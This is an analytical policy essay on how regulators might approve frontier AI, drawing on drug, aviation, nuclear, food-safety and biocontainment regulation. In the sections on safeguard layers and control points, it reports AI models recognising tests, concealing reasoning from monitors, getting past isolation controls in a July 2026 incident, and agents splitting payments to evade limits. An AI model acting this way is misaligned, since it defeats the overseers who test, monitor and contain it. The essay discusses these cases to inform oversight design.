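Approval often comes with a commitment to do further studies, known as Phase 4, on several thousand patients. By then the company is selling the drug, so it has less reason to hurry. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments, or 31%. AI Now Institute likewise finds that the FDA's power falls sharply once a drug is on the market. An AI regulator that wanted developers to keep studying a model after approval would do better to issue a permit that expires unless the developer delivers the study.

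### How a veto changes what companies test

Suppose a good trial costs $100 million, and a drug would earn its maker $500 million whether or not it works, because patients cannot tell the difference. Without a regulator, the company makes more money by skipping the trial. If the FDA bans the sale of drugs that have not passed a trial, the company earns nothing by skipping it. A company that thinks its drug has a 60% chance of passing expects to make 0.6 × $500 million − $100 million, or $200 million, so it runs the trial. If it thinks the chance is only 10%, it expects to lose $50 million and drops the drug.

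The numbers are invented, but Carpenter and Ezell describe the same incentive. A regulator usually wants stronger evidence than a company would want for itself, so companies run more tests and follow the regulator's methods more closely. Most of the cost of approval comes from these tests rather than the official review. Drug companies also make most of their profit from their newest products, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. An AI developer that releases several models a year would have at least as strong a reason.

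Approval also affects who chooses the measure of success. A drug company and FDA staff agree on an end point, the outcome used to judge the drug, such as survival or the shrinking of a tumour. The AI Now Institute contrasts this with red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI model misbehave. In red-teaming, the company usually chooses what to measure, and testers look for faults without checking whether the model does what the company claims.

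A veto would also give AI developers more reason to train their models for the test, so the veto's value depends on how good the test is.

### Six conditions, two years later

Drug approval relies on conditions that took decades to develop. Carpenter and Ezell identify six of them and examine how far frontier AI met them in 2024. They conclude that the conditions for effective approval might not exist yet, but that new policies or changes in the industry could create them.

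A regulator has to be able to identify the product. A molecule is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took it. An AI model is easier to change. People can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or connect it to other software, and either may alter what it can do. In 2024 it was unclear when a modified model should count as a new one, and this has become harder to settle because developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers. A statute could let regulators approve a particular set of weights together with particular tools and safeguards, and require a new application for any important change, but regulators would still have to decide which changes are important.

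An AI model can also cause harm before release. A drug that fails its trials is unlikely to hurt anyone sitting on a shelf, but a thief can copy an unreleased model, and the model may do damage while its developer is still studying it. Approval at release would have come too late to prevent the attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Approval for frontier models therefore probably needs an earlier checkpoint, before a large training run or before staff give a new model access to tools.

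The companies are easier to identify than the product. It was clear in 2024 who trained the leading models. Carpenter and Ezell were less sure about the firms that adapt and deploy them, which often lack the money, expertise and access to test them properly. California, New York and Illinois have since imposed duties on frontier developers, and to comply, those companies will need staff who deal with regulators, as banks and drug companies do. This condition now largely holds for the original developers, but not for people who adapt open-weight models.

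Measuring risk is still the biggest weakness. Drug reviewers know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have decades of data on how often liver damage occurs and what it leads to. AI testers may be able to list possible harms but not assign probabilities to them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. They may also be unable to complete the list. Carpenter and Ezell point out that financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The list for AI has since improved, and Amodei now names four risks that he considers definite enough for mandatory tests. But nobody has reliable probabilities for them, and these have become harder to obtain because some models recognise when they are being tested.

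It also matters whether a regulator can see that a company has carried out its tests. A drug trial is hard to keep secret because it involves a registered drug, a clinic, patients and usually outside scientists. An AI company can test a model thousands of times overnight and discard the results it dislikes. Carpenter and Ezell found developers' records inconsistent and incomplete. They compared this with banking, where American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. Biden's reporting requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in 2025, and state laws have since restored some disclosure. Legislators could do much more without any new science by making developers register each safety test before running it, so that a missing result would be obvious.

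Developing and selling an unapproved drug is hard to hide, partly because insurers pay only for recognised treatments. AI lacks this check because businesses don't need an insurer to pay for the models they use. Carpenter and Ezell saw some hope that data centres could detect frontier training, because it needs so much computing power. Detection by data centres is still the best prospect, but customers can disguise or split the work, and it depends on cooperation from countries with weaker rules.

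The FDA has a manageable number of companies to watch, and the cost of training keeps the number of frontier AI developers small too. Doctors and insurers provide a second check on drugs that AI still lacks, although Europe's new liability rules for software may supply part of one.

Approval before release is therefore more practical than it was in 2024 for a short list of known dangers in models from a few large companies, but it is no more practical as a general guarantee of safety. Carpenter and Ezell thought that perhaps the greatest obstacle was that AI evaluations lack the large samples and well-defined risks that drug regulators work with. Registration and better records would make AI tests easier to see, but they would not provide large samples of real use.

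Carpenter and Ezell would start with lighter rules and learn from them, as the United States did with drugs before 1938, but they acknowledge that this might not work for the most severe AI risks.

### Approval without an explanation

The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and psychiatrists have long prescribed it to stabilise the mood of people with bipolar disorder, though scientists still cannot fully explain why it works. Lithium is a counterexample to the claim by Stanovsky and colleagues that tests before release protect the public only if testers have a causal theory.

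London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, draws on cases like lithium to argue that when people understand a causal system poorly, as they often do in medicine, a method's accuracy can matter more than whether anyone can explain its results. He was writing about AI systems that help doctors make decisions, whose answers people can often check against what happened to the patient. His argument is weaker for a general-purpose model whose worst possible failure has never occurred.

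Randomised trials allow regulators to approve a drug without an explanation of how it works. Researchers assign patients at random to receive either the drug or a placebo or standard treatment. Any difference between the two groups should then come from the treatment or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance would be likely to produce. Neither the random assignment nor the calculation requires knowing what the drug does inside the body.

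The FDA treats theory and sampling as partial substitutes. For many years it generally expected two convincing trials, although the law has allowed approval on one trial and supporting evidence since 1997 (Gibson Dunn, *One and Done*). In February 2026 two of the agency's leaders made one trial the default. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) acknowledge that a second trial reduces the risk of a false positive. A drug that does nothing has about a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial in one trial, or 250 in 10,000. Its chance of looking beneficial in two trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000.

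They argue that companies now know much more about how their drugs work, and that this knowledge can partly replace a second trial. If a drug's mechanism is "nebulous", the FDA may still ask for more trials. The change is controversial, and Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced it. But it makes sense that a regulator needs more sampling when it has less theory, and by this principle AI would require a great deal of sampling.

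Prasad and Makary also observe that repeating a trial does not correct a flaw in its design. If a company compares its drug with a poor alternative, it may reach the wrong conclusion in four trials as easily as in one. Likewise, repeating an AI evaluation does not help if the model distinguishes the test from ordinary use.

A regulator can approve a product without a causal theory if it has a sample it can trust, and such a sample has to resemble later use. Patients in a drug trial are usually healthier and more closely supervised than the people who take the drug afterwards, but doctors know roughly how the groups differ. Testing an AI model has a problem that drug trials do not, because some users will search for requests that the testers left out.

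Failures should also be roughly independent. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000 because of a rare gene, that patient's reaction does not cause anybody else's. Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so a request that gets past its safeguards once is likely to work for anyone who learns it. A model with a very low average failure rate could fail thousands of times in a day after someone published such a request.

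Somebody must also notice the failures. Staff in a drug trial examine patients for side effects, but a programmer may not discover for months that a model has put a security hole in their software.

These problems are much smaller when one organisation uses AI for one repetitive task. A hospital could test a transcription system on a random sample of its own recordings, have people check the transcripts, and get a good estimate of the error rate without knowing how the system works.

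### What a clean record proves

Even with a perfect sample, *n* independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million clean trials. After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would produce a million failures if people used the product a billion times. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16%. The formula assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they would notice only half of them, a clean record gives a bound of about 6/*n*.

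Drug trials have the same limit. The largest Phase 3 trials in the FDA's guide have 3,000 participants, many of whom may be in the comparison group, so a trial could easily miss a side effect that kills one patient in 2,000. Society accepts this because the drug may help people who are already ill, and because its side effects harm patients one at a time, which gives doctors a chance to notice a pattern. Neither reason applies to an AI model that might help someone start a pandemic.

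Aviation has a much stricter target. A function whose failure would be catastrophic, such as flight control, may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is 340,000 years for one aircraft system or 340 years for a thousand copies running at the same time.

Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before it failed, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years for the first failure.

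They also examined two ways to avoid so much testing. In the first, engineers repair a program each time it fails and project how reliable it will become. In one experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet its target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take more than 300,000 years.

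The other method is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the answer most of them give. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions, tested on a million inputs, failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Developers who use one AI model to check another should expect a similar problem, particularly if both models were trained on much of the same data.

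AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can test many more copies of a system at once. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford to run more than ten copies of an aircraft system, but a large AI company could, at considerable expense, run a million copies of a model. Together, those copies would complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. For AI, running enough trials is therefore a smaller obstacle than making them resemble real use.

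### How aviation certifies software

Aviation regulators control how a company writes and checks its software, rather than requiring a measured failure rate. Engineers work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed, and set a numerical target for the system that performs it. They can estimate how often the system's hardware will fail from data on parts that wear out or break. Regulators treat software differently because it does not wear out, and its faults are mistakes that have been there from the start.

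DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development records because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. NASA reaches a similar conclusion. Because nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion, it recommends developing critical software by the most rigorous means available. It considers these to be formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification.

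*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the five levels of DO-178C, which depend on how serious a failure would be. At the strictest level, engineers must be able to trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They must account for any code they can't trace to a requirement, even if it works. Someone other than the person who produced the evidence must review it.

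The record of this approach is very good, but not perfect. *Bounding the Black Box* repeats a claim from a 2011 source that no commercial aircraft has crashed because certified software failed. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its specification required. Controlling the development process can show that engineers built what they specified, but the specification itself may be dangerous.

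Doctors did not understand lithium, so regulators relied on a sample of patients. Aviation regulators cannot get a large enough sample, so they rely instead on engineers who can read the software and explain what each part is for. Regulators of frontier models cannot rely on either method to rule out rare, severe harms, because testers cannot sample enough realistic attacks and engineers cannot trace a model's behaviour through its weights. The objection from Stanovsky and colleagues still holds for these harms.

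### Adapting aviation's methods to AI

*Bounding the Black Box*, published in April 2026, proposes a numerical certificate for neural networks, the type of system that underlies modern AI. A regulator would choose an acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which it must hold. For a car's automatic brakes, the conditions might include a certain amount of glare or damage to the camera lens. The paper compares the regulator's choice to setting a speed limit, since both require society to accept some accidents.

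The developer then has to show that its system meets the limit. A program takes an image, alters it at random many times within the permitted conditions, and records the highest confidence score the network gives to any wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a bell curve, the size of the curve's tail gives an estimate of how often a wrong answer would score highest overall. The program can therefore estimate the chance of an error even when none occurred in testing, which it could not do by counting failures.

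The accuracy of that estimate depends on the assumption about the tail. When the researchers tested a language model on text with random typing errors, the scores often did not follow a bell curve. The estimates still came within 0.17 percentage points of the correct values. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the paper's target of one failure in a billion.

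The paper also uses Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, the formula requires ln(100)/(2 × 10^−18), or about 2.3 × 10^18 samples. A computer checking a billion images a second would need more than 70 years. A margin of one in a thousand requires only about 2.3 million samples, so the method could be practical for narrow systems with modest targets. The method does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the permitted range, and the paper's braking example is a demonstration rather than the certification of a real system.

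The most useful part of the proposal is how it divides the work. Officials would have to state publicly how much risk they accept before the developer runs its tests, and an outsider could repeat the tests later. A regulator could use this procedure with a different statistical method.

Zietsman accepts that DO-178C breaks down for AI models. He quotes European aviation experts who describe the link between requirements and implementation in machine learning as "statistical rather than deterministic". He would instead apply aviation's rules to the documents that govern a model, such as a company's standing instructions to an AI agent. Each document would have to define success, specify how someone will check the results, and state when it stops being valid.

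Zietsman takes the last requirement from DO-330, aviation's standard for the tools engineers use to certify software. If the conditions in which a tool operates change, its user must show that the old approval still applies. If the tool itself changes, the user must analyse the effects and repeat any part of the approval that they call into question. This is a good rule for modified AI models because the developer would have to show that a change was harmless. The rest of the proposal achieves less, since a model may not follow even a perfectly clear document. His evidence that many such documents are inadequate comes from a checklist he designed and promotes.

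The aviation industry is developing its own standard for AI, and EUROCAE, a European standards body, set December 2026 as the target date. According to Zietsman, the draft replaces the tracing of code with requirements to define the conditions in which the system will operate, record where its data and model came from, and set statistical limits on its performance. These requirements could suit a system that recognises runways from the air, but they are harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody can define all the conditions in which people will use it.

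### What approval has prevented and cost

Medical devices offer some of the best evidence on whether stricter approval prevents harm. In the years after 2005, European rules allowed many devices onto the market with less clinical evidence than the FDA wanted. In a 2016 BMJ study, Thomas Hwang and colleagues examined 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that Europe approved between 2005 and 2010. Safety alerts or recalls later affected 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27%) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After adjusting for differences between the devices, the researchers estimated that the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for those approved first in Europe (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

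The comparison was not randomised, so companies may have taken their riskier devices to Europe because approval was easier there, which would exaggerate the effect of the rules. European patients also got some useful devices earlier, a benefit that recall counts don't measure.

In a 1973 study of the 1962 US drug amendments, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the loss from strict approval. He found that the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half after the amendments, and he attributed nearly all of the decline to them. He concluded that patients had lost more from going without new drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones.

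Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. They also objected to counting drugs, because a minor variation on an existing medicine counts as much as a cure for a new disease. Henry Grabowski and colleagues later compared the United States with Britain and found that research productivity had fallen more steeply in the United States, so the amendments probably caused part of the decline, though less than Peltzman thought.

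Delay would probably cost AI developers less than it cost drug companies, if officials kept to a review of about 30 days, like the one Hassabis has proposed. AI regulators would also have a reason to be too cautious, as drug regulators do, because the public can see the victims of a wrongly approved product, while the people who would have benefited from a delayed one seldom know it.

Strict approval does not always drive an industry to countries with looser rules. European drug regulators long accepted weaker experiments and less complete dossiers than the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell report that Europe then moved towards the American standard, and that many observers now consider its drug regulation stricter. Hassabis's plan to test foreign models before they enter the American market could apply the same pressure in AI, but it would not stop people from downloading open-weight models.

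## Limiting harm when its probability is unknown

When nobody can show that a dangerous failure is rare enough, a regulator can still limit the damage it would do. American officials licensed nuclear power plants on this basis for nearly two decades. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the plants' regulator, published WASH-740, a study of a severe accident at a large reactor. It estimated that the worst case could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Experts' estimates of the chance of a major release of radiation ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year.

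### Reactors without a risk estimate

The commission therefore concentrated on what an accident would do. An applicant had to analyse the maximum credible accident, the worst one that engineers considered realistic. This was usually a break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Under the siting rules of 1962, a person at the edge of the site could receive no more than 25 rem of radiation to the whole body in the first two hours, which is five times what an American nuclear worker may now receive in a year. Engineers following the commission's guidance assumed that the core had melted and released half of its iodine into the containment building, and they did not have to estimate how likely this was.

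Engineers also built in safety margins. For the wartime reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, the physicists wanted 1,500 fuel channels, but the DuPont company's engineers built 2,004. Soon after the reactor started up in September 1944, it shut down because xenon produced by the reaction was absorbing neutrons. Fuel in the spare channels overcame the problem. The margin protected the reactor's output rather than lives, but it worked against a problem the designers had not foreseen.

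Defence in depth means using several separate barriers, so that the failure of any one does not cause harm. In a typical reactor, metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes and the cooling water, and a containment building encloses the vessel. Emergency pumps supply water if the normal cooling fails.

Officials still had to judge probability when they decided which accidents were "credible". They left out a burst reactor vessel, for example, because they thought it too unlikely to plan for. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over in 1975, and in *Safe Enough?* (2021) its historian, Thomas Wellock, describes the long effort to replace such judgements with calculation.

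The first full calculation of reactor accident risk, WASH-1400, appeared in October 1975, when the United States already had more than 50 commercial reactors. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology diagrammed the ways an accident could unfold and estimated the chance of each step from data on pumps, valves and human error. The team put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that licensing had mainly focused on.

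Reviewers concluded in 1978 that WASH-1400 had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open, and about half its core melted. The accident is evidence for both planning for the worst case and calculating risks. The plant had a strong containment building because of worst-case planning, and the building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. But operators were badly prepared for a small leak, which WASH-1400 had identified as important, because attention had gone to breaks in large pipes.

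Some people already reason about AI in a similar way. Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard have written a "pre-mortem" of a terrorist attack that uses AI, which they define as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. They expect such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded model that its developer still controls, as Casper explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two sceptics of apocalyptic forecasts, also argues that people should examine how a catastrophe could happen before they trust precise-looking probabilities. People who disagree about the odds could still agree on which scenarios a developer must plan for.

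An AI regulator would find it harder than a nuclear regulator to set an upper limit on the damage. A reactor core contains a known amount of radioactive material, so engineers can calculate the largest possible release. The most damage an AI agent can do depends on what it can access. If it works on a closed network with copies of a few files, its operator can describe the worst outcome fairly well, but nobody can do that for a model that strangers have downloaded and connected to their own tools.

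### When barriers fail together

Suppose three barriers each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But if the barriers share a power supply, and a power cut defeats all three once in every 1,000 times they are needed, the chance of losing all of them is about 0.001 + 0.000001, or roughly one in 1,000, which is a thousand times higher than the calculation that assumed independence.

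A fourth barrier on the same power supply would barely help, but if one of the original three had its own supply, a power cut would defeat only the other two. The third would still work 99 times out of 100, so the chance of losing all three would fall to about 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.000001, or one in 90,000.

In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and accidentally set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor, because their cables ran close together. Operators had to improvise another way to pump in water. In 2011 a tsunami at Fukushima in Japan flooded most of the plant's backup generators and electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted.

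AI companies also describe their safeguards as layers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists several that OpenAI used for GPT-5, including training the model to refuse dangerous requests, automatically monitoring conversations, and taking action against users' accounts. Casper thinks the tools are reasonably well developed for models that stay under their developer's control, and that a company using all of them can make consistent misuse very difficult, though not impossible.

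These layers have some obvious shared causes:

- **Copying:** a company's filters, monitoring and account bans all depend on users reaching the model through the company's computers. Anyone who steals the weights escapes all three at once, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model.
- **Similar models:** an AI model that checks another may have the same blind spots.
- **Hidden reasoning:** monitors often read the text a model produces as it works through a task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring depends on how reliably this text and the model's actions reveal unsafe behaviour. A model that had learnt to conceal its plans would therefore have escaped its alignment training and weakened the monitor too.
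- **The same people:** one rushed team may approve the tests, configure the monitors and set the agent's permissions.

Some AI models may already hide their reasoning. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* repeats an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some unreleased models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or misleading the people who monitor them. This evidence is second-hand and does not show how often such behavior occurs.

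The July incident at OpenAI is better documented. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced its models' safeguards to test their full hacking ability, and the models then got past the controls meant to isolate them. The test weakened one barrier and relied more heavily on another. The company has since cut its training systems off from the live internet, and it has its strongest models continually try to break out.

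A regulator could require developers to list the causes that would defeat more than one safeguard, and to show that at least one safeguard would survive each of them. They could do this without knowing the failure rates. But the list will omit causes that nobody has thought of. People at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, for example, had not anticipated that a candle could start a fire that disabled several safety systems.

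### Two views of complicated systems

Social scientists have long disagreed about how well extra barriers and better management can prevent accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the Three Mile Island accident and argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody expects, and so tightly coupled that one failure causes the next before anyone can intervene. He thought serious accidents in such systems were inevitable, though they may be rare. Safety devices can add to the problem, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, pieces of metal that the builders had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow concluded that the United States should give up nuclear power.

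Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, developed high reliability theory to explain why some organisations doing dangerous work had so few accidents. They found that young crews on aircraft carriers landed planes safely on a crowded deck at night, despite high turnover. Crews trained constantly and checked one another's work, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Decisions passed to whoever knew most about the immediate problem, regardless of rank.

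Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to favour high reliability theory, since no weapon had gone off by accident, but he found a long series of near misses, some caused by safety measures. In the 1960s, for example, bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew over an early-warning radar station in Greenland to confirm that it was still there. One of them crashed a few miles away in 1968. If it had hit the station and a weapon had exploded, the loss of the radar could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

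Neither theory is easy to test. Perrow gave no accident rate, so no period without an accident can refute him. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so their sample would have excluded any with the same habits and a bad record. In a 2009 article, the engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued that both sides confuse reliability with safety. A system can cause an accident even when every part does exactly what its designers specified, as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes later showed.

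AI agents have both of Perrow's features when they work quickly across many connected systems. His theory supports delaying any action that nobody can undo and having fewer connections between agents. The Berkeley work supports giving staff the authority to stop a training run without first having to persuade others. OpenAI recently paused training and held back a model, which suggests that someone there can stop work, at least under the public attention that followed the July incident. But carrier crews become reliable by repeating a familiar task thousands of times, and AI staff have less chance to do this because their companies replace models every few months.

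### Control points in food

Food companies faced a problem in the 1960s that AI testers would recognise. The Pillsbury company was making food for astronauts with NASA and the US Army, and it realised that it would have to use up much of each batch to prove the food safe by testing it. If one packet in 1,000 is contaminated, testing 60 packets finds a bad one only about 6% of the time. Pillsbury decided to control the process instead. Its method became hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP, which has seven steps. They apply quite naturally to milk and, in a made-up example, to an AI agent that pays a company's invoices:

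| Step | Milk pasteurisation | AI agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the hazard | Raw milk can carry *Salmonella*, *Listeria* and other bacteria | A forged invoice could lead the agent to pay a criminal |
| 2. Find the control point | The heater and the tube that holds the hot milk | The payment system that every transfer goes through |
| 3. Set a limit | At least 72°C for 15 seconds | Without a person's approval, $1,000 per payment and $5,000 per day |
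| 4. Monitor | A thermometer records the temperature continuously | Ordinary software checks the amount of every payment and the day's total |
| 5. Correct | A valve sends underheated milk back, and staff find the fault | The software blocks the payment and suspends the agent, and staff check its recent payments |
| 6. Verify | Staff check the thermometer and test the milk for an enzyme that proper heating destroys | Staff submit payments that break the limits, and compare the records with bank statements |
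| 7. Keep records | Temperature charts, repairs and diverted milk | A log that the agent cannot alter |

The payment controls work even if nobody knows why the agent accepted a forged invoice. They act on the transfer, which is easy to measure, and the software that checks it is simple enough for an engineer to understand completely. The agent's mistakes can still cost the company up to $5,000 a day, a limit the company set in advance.

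A control point protects people only if everything dangerous has to pass through it. This is harder to ensure with an agent than with milk, because the agent may find a way around the control. It could split one large payment into several small ones, so the company also needs a daily limit. Food plants have had a simpler version of this problem. In 1985, milk from an Illinois dairy caused more than 16,000 confirmed cases of *Salmonella* infection and many more unconfirmed ones, although the dairy pasteurised its milk. Investigators suspected that a connection between the pipes had let raw milk into the pasteurised supply.

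HACCP does not work when nobody can set a measurable limit. The limit for milk works because scientists measured how fast heat kills the bacteria, and a thermometer shows whether the milk got hot enough. No comparable instrument shows whether an agent is deceiving its user or how close a model is to escaping human control. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, reports that one proposed federal framework relied on things that did not yet exist, including metrics for loss of control. A company could write "the agent must remain under control" in the third row of the table, but its staff could not monitor or verify it.

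When regulators can't estimate the probability of a harm, they can sometimes measure something related to it. Hashim and colleagues describe a provision of the SAFE AI Act, one of the bills before Congress, that would let federal officials limit how quickly a model's capabilities grow or limit the inputs to its development. Officials can count one such input, computing power, at least if developers report it honestly. The growth of capabilities is closer to what people worry about, but measuring it depends on evaluations. Nobody has shown how much computing power is safe, so a limit on it would also lack the kind of evidence that supports the limit for milk.

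### Whether HACCP reduced illness

The Department of Agriculture issued the best-known American HACCP rule, for meat and poultry, in 1996. Slaughterhouses and processing plants adopted it between 1998 and 2000, starting with the largest. Over roughly the next decade, illness from one dangerous strain of *E. coli* fell by nearly half. But the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2011 that *Salmonella* infections had not fallen in 15 years.

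This evidence is hard to interpret. The department had already banned that strain of *E. coli* from ground beef in 1994, so the decline cannot all be attributed to the HACCP rule. People also catch *Salmonella* from eggs, vegetables and pets, which the rule did not cover. The rule also included standards and tests for bacteria in raw meat, and national illness counts don't show their effect separately from that of the seven steps.

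The economists Travis Minor and Matthew Parrett estimated in 2017 that a HACCP rule for juice had prevented roughly 500 illnesses a year. Juice makers can usually kill the bacteria with heat or another treatment, but plants that sell raw chicken have no step that reliably does so. HACCP seems to work best where one step nearly eliminates the hazard. For AI, that favours spending limits and restricted permissions over attempts to monitor a model's intentions.

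### Safety cases

In July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. A maintenance crew had removed a pump's safety valve, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. The walls between parts of the platform could resist fire but not an explosion. Someone had switched the firefighting pumps to manual control to protect divers, and nobody could reach the pumps once the fire had started. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case, and British law required one from 1992.

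A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. For the agent that pays invoices, the main claim might be that fraud through the agent cannot cost the company more than $5,000 in a day. It would follow from three others:

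1. The agent has no way to move money except through the payment system.
2. The payment system enforces the daily limit whatever the agent requests.
3. The agent cannot change the payment system or approve its own requests.

The company could support these claims with a list of the agent's passwords, tests of the software, and a record of who can change it. It does not need to know how often a forged invoice would fool the agent, because it assumes that one will. Nuclear engineers reasoned the same way when they assumed that the core had melted. A reviewer could also refute the argument with specific evidence. For example, finding an old password that gives the agent direct access to the bank would disprove the first claim, and the main claim with it.

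Joshua Clymer and colleagues applied the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They say a developer can argue that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. The argument from incapability was enough for early chatbots, but it gets harder to make as models improve. The argument from controls requires the least knowledge of the model, although someone must still predict what a very capable model might try. A safety case for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon also has no equivalent of the $5,000 cap, and the developer cannot simply leave a missing number out of the argument.

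The main danger is that people write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and broke up, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and the people who should have caught this had approved the work.

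OpenAI now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. These are useful steps, but an internal group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee the decisions, so OpenAI doesn't have to convince anyone outside. Leveson has criticised safety cases for inviting people to look only for evidence that a system is safe, and she would have them try to show that it is unsafe.

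### Graded containment in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learnt to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared the work might create a new disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. Nobody could calculate the risk of any experiment, so the attendees ranked experiments by how dangerous they seemed and set stricter precautions for the more dangerous ones.

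The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms. For riskier experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria, and in one category no more than one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. DNA from primates required stricter containment than DNA from frogs because it seemed more likely to carry a virus that could infect people. This ranking was an informed guess, but it gave biologists an order in which to proceed.

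NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Other work indicated that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to start an epidemic. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed only basic precautions.

Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can start with strict rules and loosen them later without ending research in their field. The danger turned out to be small, so the case does little to show that containment prevented a disaster. The meeting left out biological weapons, and the guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money. AI developers would find it harder to relax rules safely because evidence about one model may not apply to the next. Biologists used the same strain of bacteria for years,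 so a reassuring result continued to apply.

### An AI hazard scale

Biologists use four biosafety levels, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy document that circulated in November 2026, would create something similar for AI. The document names no sponsor. Senator Maria Cantwell released a separate six-part plan on 7 October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write risk-based safety standards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

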